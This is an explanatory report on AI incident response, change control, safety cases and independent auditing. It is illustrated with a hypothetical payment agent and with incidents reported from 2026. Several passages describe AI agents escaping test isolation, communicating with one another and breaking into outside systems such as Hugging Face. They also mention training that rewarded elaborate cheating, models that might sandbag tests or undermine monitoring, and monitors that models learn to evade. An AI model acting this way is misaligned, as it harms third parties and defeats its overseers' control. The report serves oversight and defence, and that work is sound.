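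An internal safety group may check each decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The weakness of this arrangement is that both belong to the organisation that wants to release the model. OpenAI has also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should need structured safety documentation even to continue a frontier training run.

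### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of a test changing a decision is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release the update in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release because the new model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

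A payment agent might fail in the same way by correcting a supplier's bank details when its job was only to report the mismatch. A more capable model may be more likely to do this because it can find more ways to finish a task.

The decision went against OpenAI's commercial interest, since a competitor could release a model that month. That makes it better evidence that the test works than any number of approvals. It doesn't show that OpenAI would decide the same way next time. To judge that, outsiders would need to know the pass mark, the score, and whether the company had set the mark beforehand. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December, describes system cards for a later model, GPT-6.2, which include tests of whether agents exceed their permissions in realistic work.

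### Which changes void earlier results

Engineers use change control to decide which tests to repeat when part of a system changes. Repeating every test after every change would be safest but would discourage useful repairs. For the payment company, the main cases might be these.

| Change | Results it voids | Results the company can keep |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the agent's model | How often the agent issues harmful instructions, and how many of them the monitor catches | Tests of the spending limit |
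| New version of the monitor's model | Detection and false-alarm rates, and how often the monitor and register check miss the same invoice | Tests of the agent's own behaviour |
| Reworded instructions to the agent | How often it issues harmful instructions | Tests of the spending limit and the shutdown |
| New tool or permission | The hazard analysis, permission tests and shutdown drills | Tests of unchanged code |
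| Higher spending limit | The number of harmful instructions that the other controls must stop | The monitor's result on payments below the old limit |
| Suppliers in a new country | Every rate measured on the old invoices | Tests of the shutdown |

Replacing the agent's model can invalidate the monitor's test results even if the monitor stays the same, because the new model will make different mistakes. A company that rents its model may not know when the model has changed. Its contract should let it stay on a fixed version and require the provider to give it enough notice to test the next one.

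A regression test repeats old tests to find out whether a change has broken something that used to work. Suppose the old monitor missed 10 of 3,000 false invoices and the new one misses 20. Both miss fewer than the pass mark of 1 in 100, so a manager who looked only at the pass mark would install the update. Comparing the results invoice by invoice shows that the new monitor catches 5 invoices the old one missed but misses 15 that the old one caught.

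Some results will change between any two runs because the model's output varies, but chance changes should go both ways about equally. If the update had made no real difference, 15 or more of the 20 changes would be for the worse only about 2 per cent of the time. Staff should look at the 15 results that got worse. If they all involve a change of bank details, the update has given fraudsters an opening that doesn't show in the average.

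Similarly, when OpenAI identifies a way a model fails, it often builds a fixed set of tasks to test for that failure and repeats it on later models. It also tracks how often monitors flag misbehaviour from one training step to the next. Developers gradually tune their systems to fixed tasks, so the payment company needs the old invoices to find regressions and fresh ones to decide whether the new monitor meets its pass mark.

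### Agreeing changes in advance

Medical regulators have found a way to permit frequent updates while keeping control of them. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for software that improves through retraining on new scans. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

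The plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how it will carry out and test each change, including the data it will use, the results required and how it will deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. A change that follows the plan needs no further review. One that fails its tests can't go ahead under the plan, and one that falls outside it may need a new submission.

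The payment company's auditors could approve a plan like this that lets staff retrain the monitor every month on new kinds of fraud, provided each version met the pass mark on invoices the auditors kept secret and raised false alarms on no more than 1 per cent of genuine invoices. Staff would need a new approval before letting the monitor release payments by itself, however well it scored.

The method is harder to apply to a frontier model. A program that detects tumours does one task and has a measurable error rate, so its maker can say what an update is for. Retraining a general-purpose model can change thousands of abilities, some of them unintentionally. A developer could still agree in advance on narrow changes, such as a stricter misuse filter, and treat a newly trained model as a new product.

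### What failed at OpenAI in July 2026

The breach of Hugging Face began in a test. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents that should have been isolated from one another and from the internet found ways to communicate and get online. They then broke into outside systems to look for answers to their tasks. METR counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, about 700 of which joined the attack.

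According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, during training. An internal team noticed such behaviour in late May, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June didn't stop the evaluation. On 4 July the agents' activity made an internal service fail. Security staff opened an incident the next day, fixed the weaknesses they found and rebuilt the service by 8 July. The tests resumed, and agents reached the internet again that same day.

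The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers over the following days and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had got back online. Staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

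Isolation failed first, but several other controls could have limited the damage. Monitoring covered too little of what the agents were doing. The people who handled the failure on 5 July hadn't heard what the other team saw in May, so they didn't know that agents had been communicating. They repaired the service without realising that it had also failed to isolate the agents. Nobody had shown that the rebuilt service would contain them.

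The test was also badly designed. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some became more reckless the longer they worked. A safer test would let an agent report that it can't finish and would score that answer well when it is true. The payment company's trials should likewise include invoices with no matching order and give credit to an agent that passes them to staff.

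The training data had also contained a warning. When OpenAI reviewed an earlier training run, it found that elaborate cheating had become more common as training went on, and that the training had rewarded it. Counting such behaviour during the run could have allowed OpenAI to stop the model at the first stage. The company now recommends penalising such behaviour and automatically pausing a run when a serious alert comes in, according to guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

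OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused any work in its research systems that could run code or reach the internet. It assessed each kind of work before resuming it. It also removed vulnerable shared services, reduced permanent access rights and extended its monitoring. The extended monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work.

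The breakout on 20 September was an unplanned test of those changes. Monitoring detected it within 15 minutes, down from eleven days, but the work went on for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts applied, staff were slower than it allowed. According to 日本時事新聞, the system now stops the work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

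### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that dated back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a model that Anthropic used only internally. Mythos 5 had published harmful software that ran on 15 systems.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Each organisation may have assumed that the other had checked that the machines were offline. A script that tried to contact an outside server before each test, and cancelled the test if the connection succeeded, would probably have caught the mistake.

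The models' behaviour is also hard to interpret because of what they were told. An agent that attacks a company it believes to be imaginary may not attack one it knows is real. An attack on a real company does the same damage whatever the model believes, so isolation can't depend on that belief. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

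Nobody has a reliable count of such incidents. TechRadar's contributor, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, and puts the true number above 80. About half reached an outside party. He sells security services, so he has an interest in a high figure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's lawsuit alleges 80 incidents at OpenAI alone, including the July breach. No court has tested that figure yet.

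### The ten US practices

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. Its ten voluntary practices are meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also help companies that use such agents.

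The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant action without instruction, which undermines the limits its operator has set on its task or on human oversight. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions. A near-miss stops short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The National Law Review distinguishes control incidents, where the AI is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, where the computer system is the target.

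The word "uninstructed" excludes many incidents, including any in which an adversary instructed the agent. If a fraudster plants text in an invoice and the payment agent obeys it, the false payment doesn't count as a control incident. A payment the agent makes to the same supplier to clear a backlog that nobody asked it to clear does count. The distinction helps researchers who study how models behave, but the payment company has lost the money in both cases and should record both in the same log.

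| Stage | What the agencies recommend | For the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents the least access they need, expect them to find weaknesses, hold drills and assess the risk before each run | Let testers attack a copy of the gateway before the agent uses the real one |
| Detect | Define each agent's boundaries, monitor every layer, attack the monitors and plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its bounds | Register a decoy supplier that nobody should ever pay |
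| Respond | Stop the affected agents, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence | Freeze the queue, cancel the agent's keys and examine its other copies |
| Recover | Rebuild, and verify containment before restarting | Replay the false payment in the test copy |
| Report | Tell those affected, meet legal duties and share what happened | Tell the bank and the supplier |

The recovery practice is the most detailed, and it addresses what went wrong at OpenAI on 8 July. Before agents restart, operators should rebuild the system from versions of the model, software and settings they know are sound, and fix or report every vulnerability the agents used. They should then check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown all work, and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. Someone should record the decision to restart and the remaining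 risk. The Vanguard USA notes that agents should resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with that risk.

The agencies also warn that if developers respond to a problem during training by simply penalising the behaviour their monitor caught, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour. Recovery should neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make the next case harder to detect. OpenAI's guidelines include the related precaution of hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward it.

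TechRadar's contributor objects that the practices neglect the victims, none of whom was training or evaluating an agent when the damage occurred. He also points out that the monitoring covers the model, its software, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and access keys through which an agent acts. That omission matters for payments because the bank's record of which key sent an instruction is evidence that the agent can't alter.

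NIST plans to fill some of the gaps. At a workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. NIST may divide its general guidance on incidents the same way, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Fraudulent instructions to a payment agent would then fit into a category, even though they aren't control incidents.

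### Reporting duties and deadlines

Some reporting is compulsory, but the rules disagree about what counts and how soon a developer must report it.

| Rule | Status | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In force for signatories | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | | A death | 10 days |
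| | | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Serious safety incident | 72 hours |
| California report | Proposal | Critical incident | 48 hours |
| Senate bill on large Pentagon AI suppliers | Proposal | Security incident | 72 hours |
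| The ten US practices | Voluntary | Control incidents and near-misses | None fixed |

These deadlines generally run from when the developer learns of an incident, so a short deadline does little to speed up reporting if the company's monitoring is poor. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and that nobody detected it for 72 days. A 72-hour deadline would not have started until late September. OpenAI told Australia about a breach of a government system 84 days after it happened.

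NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at the May workshop, advises against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. It also cautions that a duty to report does not replace the ability to respond. The EU's Code allows time for analysis by asking for a brief initial report, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The initial report can therefore be limited to what happened and who is at risk.

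Gaps in coverage may matter more than the length of the deadlines. The Next Web notes that the EU's rules may not cover the model behind most of the July breach, because OpenAI used it only internally. In another case, OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with their own material. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the Code sets deadlines only for security breaches and serious harms, and that this incident was not clearly either.

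OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary reporting procedure on 16 September, and the company published six reports of worrying behaviour with it. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the company's internal safety group decides if staff disagree. Lehane goes further, arguing that the law should require developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models have breached. That would be a useful minimum, because the victim can change its passwords the same day, whereas a regulator may take weeks to read the report.

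### From near-misses to better tests

Near-misses are valuable because they are more common than losses. Under the payment company's targets, ten harmful instructions get past the monitor in ten years. The register check stops nine, and one becomes a false payment. A company that investigated only its losses would have one case to learn from in a decade instead of ten.

After each report, staff should review the hazard analysis before they write a new test. If the agent tried to pay a supplier twice after a network fault, a test with that invoice would check only that invoice. Staff should also identify and test other commands that could repeat after a fault. They should update the figures used to set the pass mark too, because it should be stricter if harmful instructions become more common.

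Investigators need good records of an incident, since an AI system may behave differently when they try to reproduce it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists the difficulty of reproducing incidents among the problems participants raised at the May workshop, along with the lack of common report formats. With a common format, a developer could turn another company's near-miss into a test before having a similar one itself.

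Companies have a strong reason to keep near-misses to themselves. The National Law Review predicts that the new definitions will influence contracts, insurance and the documents courts order companies to hand over, and it advises companies to consider having lawyers direct their investigations so that the findings stay confidential. That advice is sensible for the company, but it prevents others from learning from the findings. Aviation has addressed a similar conflict since 1976 by letting American pilots report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents get no such protection. A comparable scheme for AI could protect reports of near-misses while leaving developers liable for actual harm.

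The payment company can also decide in advance how many near-misses in a year would count as a failed test. It expects about 0.9 a year, and four or more would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. At four, staff could go back to approving every payment until they had found the cause. A long run with no near-misses isn't necessarily good news, because a broken register check would also stop recording them. One year with none would happen by chance about 41 per cent of the time, but three in a row only about 7 per cent. Staff shouldn't wait three years to find out whether the check is broken, and can test it every month by sending it a few marked false invoices.

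## Safety cases and independent verification

When the payment company finishes testing, it has a miss rate for its controls, a record of its shutdown drills, a hazard analysis and several months of results from live use. Someone must then decide whether this evidence justifies letting the agent pay suppliers unsupervised. That decision is hard to make from test reports alone, because a manager reading them can't tell which results it depends on or what the testers left out.

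Engineers in several safety-critical industries write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain has required offshore oil and gas operators to write them since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

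A safety case starts with a claim about how safe the system is and under what conditions. It breaks this claim into checkable sub-claims and gives evidence for each. The argument explains why the main claim follows if the sub-claims are true. A good case also states the remaining doubts, which engineers call defeaters.

### A short case for the payment agent

The company's main claim might be that the system will send at most one harmful payment in ten years, on average, as long as it handles only typed invoices from known suppliers and no more than 500 a day.

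| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issues at most 1 harmful instruction in 1,000 | 10 harmful instructions in a trial of 10,000 invoices | Ten is a small count, so the true rate could be as high as 1.7 in 1,000 |
| The monitor and register check together miss at most 1 harmful instruction in 1,000 | No misses on 2,995 false invoices | Fraudsters may send invoices unlike those the testers wrote |
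| No payment reaches the bank without passing both controls | The hazard analysis, and tests in which every attempt to avoid the gateway failed | Someone may connect a second payment tool |
| Staff will notice if the system or the invoices change | Change control, monthly marked invoices and a log of near-misses | The model's provider may update it without notice |

At 100,000 instructions a year, multiplying by the two rates gives 100,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 harmful payments a year. This estimate holds only if every instruction passes through the controls, and it will hold next year only if staff notice changes, so the safety case also needs the last two sub-claims. The emergency shutdown needs a separate case because it only limits the size of a loss.

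The weakest assumption is that the test invoices resemble real fraud. The company can allow for uncertainty about the agent's error rate by planning for 1.7 harmful instructions in 1,000 and tightening the controls' pass mark to about 1 miss in 1,700. Showing that the controls meet this mark takes roughly 5,100 trials without a miss. But more trials won't help if the test invoices are unlike the ones fraudsters send. An outside fraud investigator could write some of the invoices from real cases, and staff could compare the test result with the misses they find in live use.

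Suppose an assessor thinks the sub-claim about the two controls is only 60 per cent likely to be true. The probability that all four sub-claims are true then can't be above 60 per cent, even if the evidence for the other three is perfect. If the other three are each 95 per cent likely, it could be as low as 45 per cent. A company should therefore spend any remaining testing money on the weakest sub-claim, although the others are probably easier to improve.

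### How AI developers and institutes use them

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that frontier developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Its definition of a developer leaves out companies that build products on someone else's model, such as the payment company. These companies may find a safety case easier to write, because they can describe the one job their system does and the conditions it works under.

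Britain's AI Security Institute has helped write several example cases since 2024. One is a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to mount serious cyberattacks. The author lists ways the model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and argues that a model that fails the tasks couldn't cause that harm. Another, written with Redwood Research, is for a model that might have the ability. Testers play the part of a hostile agent to support the argument that the controls would stop the model even if it tried to cause harm.

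As models improve, developers will have to rely more on the second kind of argument. In its 2024 sketches, Anthropic imagines a future model whose developers can't rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately do badly in tests or undermine monitoring. A low score on a capability test would then be poor evidence that the model lacked the capability, so the safety case would have to rest on something else.

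These were exercises about hypothetical models. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using the method for real decisions. It wants developers to have documentation before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make a case for an AI model as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody predicted.

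IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's guidelines would let several senior people, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, veto a run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for any incident, and the company would consider this in their performance reviews. The Indian Express adds that developers should keep agents' records in storage that nobody can alter, and decide what level of test recognition would block a run. Unalterable records would make the evidence in a safety case easier to trust. The guidelines cover only training, not internal or public use.

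In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi isn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thinks fully implementing them would be "miles ahead" of present practice. The vetoes are a real safeguard, but like OpenAI's existing safety reviews, they leave the decision with the company.

### The Nimrod review

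On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, a danger that had been present for decades. The aircraft's recent safety case should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems, which wrote most of it, left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. The Ministry of Defence's independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without examining it properly.

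Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight on separately written programs, thinks the method itself encourages this mistake. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give less weight to other evidence. At the payment company, an author with 2,995 clean trials might never ask whether someone in accounts has connected a second payment tool.

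Leveson's remedy is to have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a related method, eliminative argumentation. The author lists every reason to doubt a claim, and confidence in the claim rises only as evidence removes those reasons. If the payment company lists 12 doubts and removes nine, a reader can see which three remain, though one serious doubt may outweigh several small ones. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter safety cases, written mostly by the people who operate the system, and suggested renaming them "risk cases" to remind authors of the danger.

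These remedies still let the author decide which doubts to list. OpenAI's plan to make the managers of a training run accountable for its safety case fits Haddon-Cave's advice, since those managers know the run best. But they also have the most to gain from approval, so someone else has to look for flaws in the argument. QinetiQ's failure suggests that an outside checker also needs time, access and a reason to be thorough.

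### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would show how far readers can rely on an outside audit of a frontier developer. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Access | Duration | What a clean result supports | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
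| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with misuse filters on and off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | One system has no glaring problems | Anything the company conceals, and gaps between its documents and its practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training and test logs, safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | At least several months | The company ran the tests it describes and followed its own rules in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere, and secret training runs |
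| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and internal decisions | Several years | The conclusions are very likely true, and most concealment would come to light | Highly sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across all systems; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | The conclusions hold even if the company tries to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

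Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. With "very high uncertainty", they estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, because parts of the technology, such as reliable records of how a company uses its computers, don't exist yet.

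The main difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is how much the auditors take on trust. At AAL-2 they check most or all of the company's safety case, repeat a sample of its tests, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. Suppose the payment company had recorded 10 missed invoices out of 2,995 as caught. An outsider who reran a random 300 of the 2,995 would find at least one of the false entries about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming the controls missed the same invoices again. With a sample of 100, the chance is about 29 per cent.

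Auditors can also reach a wrong conclusion by examining only part of a company. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer with a well-protected public service but poorly protected model weights. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditors had tested. Similarly, an audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the July breach. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover a company's internal use of models, its computing hardware and its decision-making.

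### New rules in California and Illinois

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. Senate Bill 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). To qualify, an auditor must show expertise in assessing AI risks and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an organisation that, for example, misrepresents its findings or has a conflict of interest.

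Sen. Jerry McNerney's office acknowledges in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the framework is voluntary. An early version gave developers a strong incentive to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the matter. That seems right while audits are still at AAL-1, since a few weeks of testing shouldn't shield a developer from a claim about something the auditors never examined.

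Under the companion law, AB 1405, California must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on nobody may carry out a "covered" audit without registering (CalMatters, 2026). SB 813 defines such an audit as one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a capability test that a developer requests voluntarily may not count. Registration gives the auditor a number, publishes details about it and lets people report misconduct, but it doesn't prove competence. The California Senate Appropriations Committee (2025) recorded an estimate that the scheme in an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade body, opposed that version.

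In September, Governor Newsom ordered officials to implement both laws faster. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others lists Illinois among the states that SB 53 has inspired. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, so the state may still need qualified auditors before California has decided who qualifies.

Brundage and colleagues suggest auditing slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident should trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring should cover anything that changes daily. They also want every audit to list the conditions under which its findings hold, including the model version, and to expire when those conditions change.

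The California report of November 2026 recommends making outside testing compulsory and licensing the verifiers. It also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. This could cover some verifiers, because someone who tests models inside a developer's offices may be a contractor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work within the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic then announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR reports that Accenture's evaluators will have access similar to that of employees. At the start of October, NPR reported only that Altman was interested in such an arrangement.

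Evaluators with that much access could catch problems that pre-release tests would miss. An evaluator who had seen OpenAI's warning signs in May and June 2026, and whose bonus didn't depend on the next model, might have objected to the tests that led to the July breach. But the objection would have changed nothing unless the evaluator could also stop the work or tell someone outside the company.

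Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools by large companies. Accenture may do excellent work at Anthropic, but a harsh report would criticise a product that another part of the firm promotes. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not address this possible conflict. Brundage and colleagues want auditing firms to strictly separate checking a client from selling it other services. Accountants learned why when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. Congress responded by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

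### Who pays and who chooses

SB 813 lets a verifier take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues support that condition but think it isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They want alternatives in place before the industry grows much larger. At AAL-3, they would require auditors to be paid by someone other than the developer.

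An evaluator can still depend on AI companies even if it refuses payment from them. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but NPR notes that it has disclosed receiving free computing and access to unreleased models, which gives it a reason to keep relations "cordial". A developer that disliked METR's findings could withdraw both. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and he wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

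The California report suggests that the state might assign verifiers to developers. An experiment in India offers good evidence for doing so. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

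The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Remeasuring a chimney's emissions is also easier than repeating six weeks of tests on a model the developer has since updated. A state that adopted the scheme for AI would need to keep the tested version available for a second team.

Developers may reasonably object to letting an outsider examine their most valuable secrets, or worry that the state will send someone unqualified. The state could let each developer reject one or two verifiers for a stated reason, such as a tie to a competitor. But unlimited rejections would let developers choose their own verifiers again.

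### Secrets, time and publication

Security is a serious concern, because each outsider with access to a model's weights gives thieves another possible way to steal them. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier companies. An auditor who works for several developers could also carry information from one to another, even unintentionally. Export controls may restrict what foreign staff can see.

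Other industries have ways to reduce these risks. When one company considers buying another, a small "clean team" may study confidential records without taking part in commercial decisions. AI auditors could work at the developer's offices, on computers that log the auditors' activity, and face penalties for leaks. Secure hardware could also let auditors test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The arrangement also has to stop the developer from watching the tests, so that the questions stay secret.

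Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors may do. Unexplained secrecy would then hurt a developer's audit result, but the developer could still protect its weights by explaining why the auditor didn't need them.

Evaluators also say that they get too little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. SecureBio had four days to test GPT-6 Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, and had to narrow its tests. Developers fear losing ground to competitors. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but an AAL-2 audit takes at least several months. An auditor who started from nothing with each model would always be late, so longer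 engagements make sense. The auditor could examine the company's systems and procedures throughout the year and need only a few weeks for each new model.

Publication also depends heavily on the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant private access through individual contracts and can influence an assessment's timing and scope, and what is published afterwards. A reader may not learn that someone softened or withheld a bad result. The voluntary standard AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest, which is why the public knows about SecureBio's four days.

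Under SB 813, verifiers must send the state annual reports that cover their methods and funding but not their findings on each model. A verifier may remove trade secrets or security details from these reports, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Lawmakers could usefully apply the same rule to audit findings, so that readers would at least know what kind of material was missing.

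### Whether enough verifiers exist

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to better audits of frontier developers, since even several million dollars a year is small compared with the cost of training their models. Qualified people are much scarcer. An AAL-2 audit needs expertise in AI evaluation, computer security and company governance, and sometimes in biology. Few organisations have all of this expertise, so Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists from others. They also want an accreditation programme and a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal.

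People with the expertise to audit frontier developers often work with them or later join them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, organizations that might carry out the audits it recommends. Tino Cuéllar, who helped write the Carnegie report on verifying developers' claims, now speaks for Anthropic and told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by California's recommendations. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report and contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, has moved to OpenAI. None of this shows that their work was biased, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it.

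California's lawmakers relaxed the limits in AB 1405 on auditors' ties to the companies they audit. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they take part in the audit, and from doing audits where a financial or employment tie would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. A longer ban would protect independence better, but it might also keep some of the few qualified people from becoming auditors.

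The state could reserve those specialists for work that needs their expertise. An ordinary accountant can check whether a shutdown drill took place on the date in the log, who approved a release and whether the company reported every test it ran. The specialists could spend their time on harder questions, such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested or whether a monitor would catch an agent that tried to evade it.
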